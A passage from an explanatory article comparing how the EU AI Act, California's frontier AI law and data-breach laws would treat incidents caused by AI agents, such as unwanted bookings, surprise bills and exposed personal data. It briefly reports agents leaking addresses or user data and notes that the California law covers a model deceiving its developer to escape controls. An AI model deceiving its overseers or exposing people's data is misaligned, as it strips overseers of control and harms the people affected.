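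Both arguments are about how to divide the loss between user and maker, and neither justifies leaving it with a stranger. The fairest arrangement would let the stranger claim from the user, whose name is on the account, and let the user recover the money from the maker if the product was at fault. But a claim is often not worth the trouble when the stranger has only lost a place in a pilates class, and the liability caps and indemnities in the current terms make it harder for the user to recover from the maker.

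### Which incidents must companies report?

According to Perez, state AI laws in the United States mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose things, and don't give anyone the power to halt a system. The reporting duties apply only above thresholds that lawmakers set with much larger harms in mind.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

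- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty to report falls on providers of high-risk systems, for which the EU is still phasing in rules. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but a personal shopping assistant wouldn't normally qualify. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and this duty may cover the models behind the large assistants.

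Only the outcome concerning fundamental rights lacks a word such as "serious" to set a minimum severity. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a broad reading could cover a single exposed inbox. Regulators probably don't want a report every time an agent emails the wrong person.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires reports only for much more serious incidents. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That sum is 20,000 times the accounting agent's bill. A model that deceives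 its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

Data-breach laws have much lower reporting thresholds. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The law doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so someone whose own assistant reveals a friend's address may have no duty to report it.

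California requires businesses to notify residents when an unauthorized person acquires certain unencrypted data, such as a name combined with a Social Security number, or an email address with its password. Businesses do not have to notify residents if the data is only a name and street address.

| Kind of harm | EU AI Act | California's frontier AI law | Data-breach laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted message or booking | Very unlikely | No | Only if it exposes personal data |
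| Unexpected bill | Only if it counts as serious harm to property | Only as part of a catastrophe | No |
| Exposed personal data | Possibly, as a breach of rights | No, unless it leads to a catastrophe | Often, depending on the data, the risk and who held it |

These rules would reveal very little about the cases. The forum reply at Meta probably comes closest to requiring a report, because employees could see user data they had no authority to access. If the data included Europeans' records, Meta may have had to tell a regulator, but a regulator doesn't have to publish such a report. The disclosure of Robb's address would be difficult to fit under any of the three rules, because he had entered it himself for buyers to use and Muse sent it to one.

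Even the Medicare intrusion might not have had to be reported under any of the three if it had happened in Europe or California. Nobody was hurt, the portal reportedly held no patient records, and the service kept running.

The public may not see the reports that are filed. California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests and plans to publish only anonymous totals each year, starting in 2027. Breach notices are more visible because they go to the people affected, and a California business that notifies more than 500 residents must also send a copy to the attorney general. Leaks of personal data will therefore tend to look like the main everyday risk from agents, since bills and unwanted messages become public only if someone chooses to talk about them.

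Refund requests and payment disputes could fill part of that gap. Albergotti's complaint to OpenAI's chatbot presumably left a record, as would a customer's call to Citi about an agent's purchase. Companies could publish how many such complaints they receive and how many lead to refunds, without naming anyone, but none of these laws requires them to.
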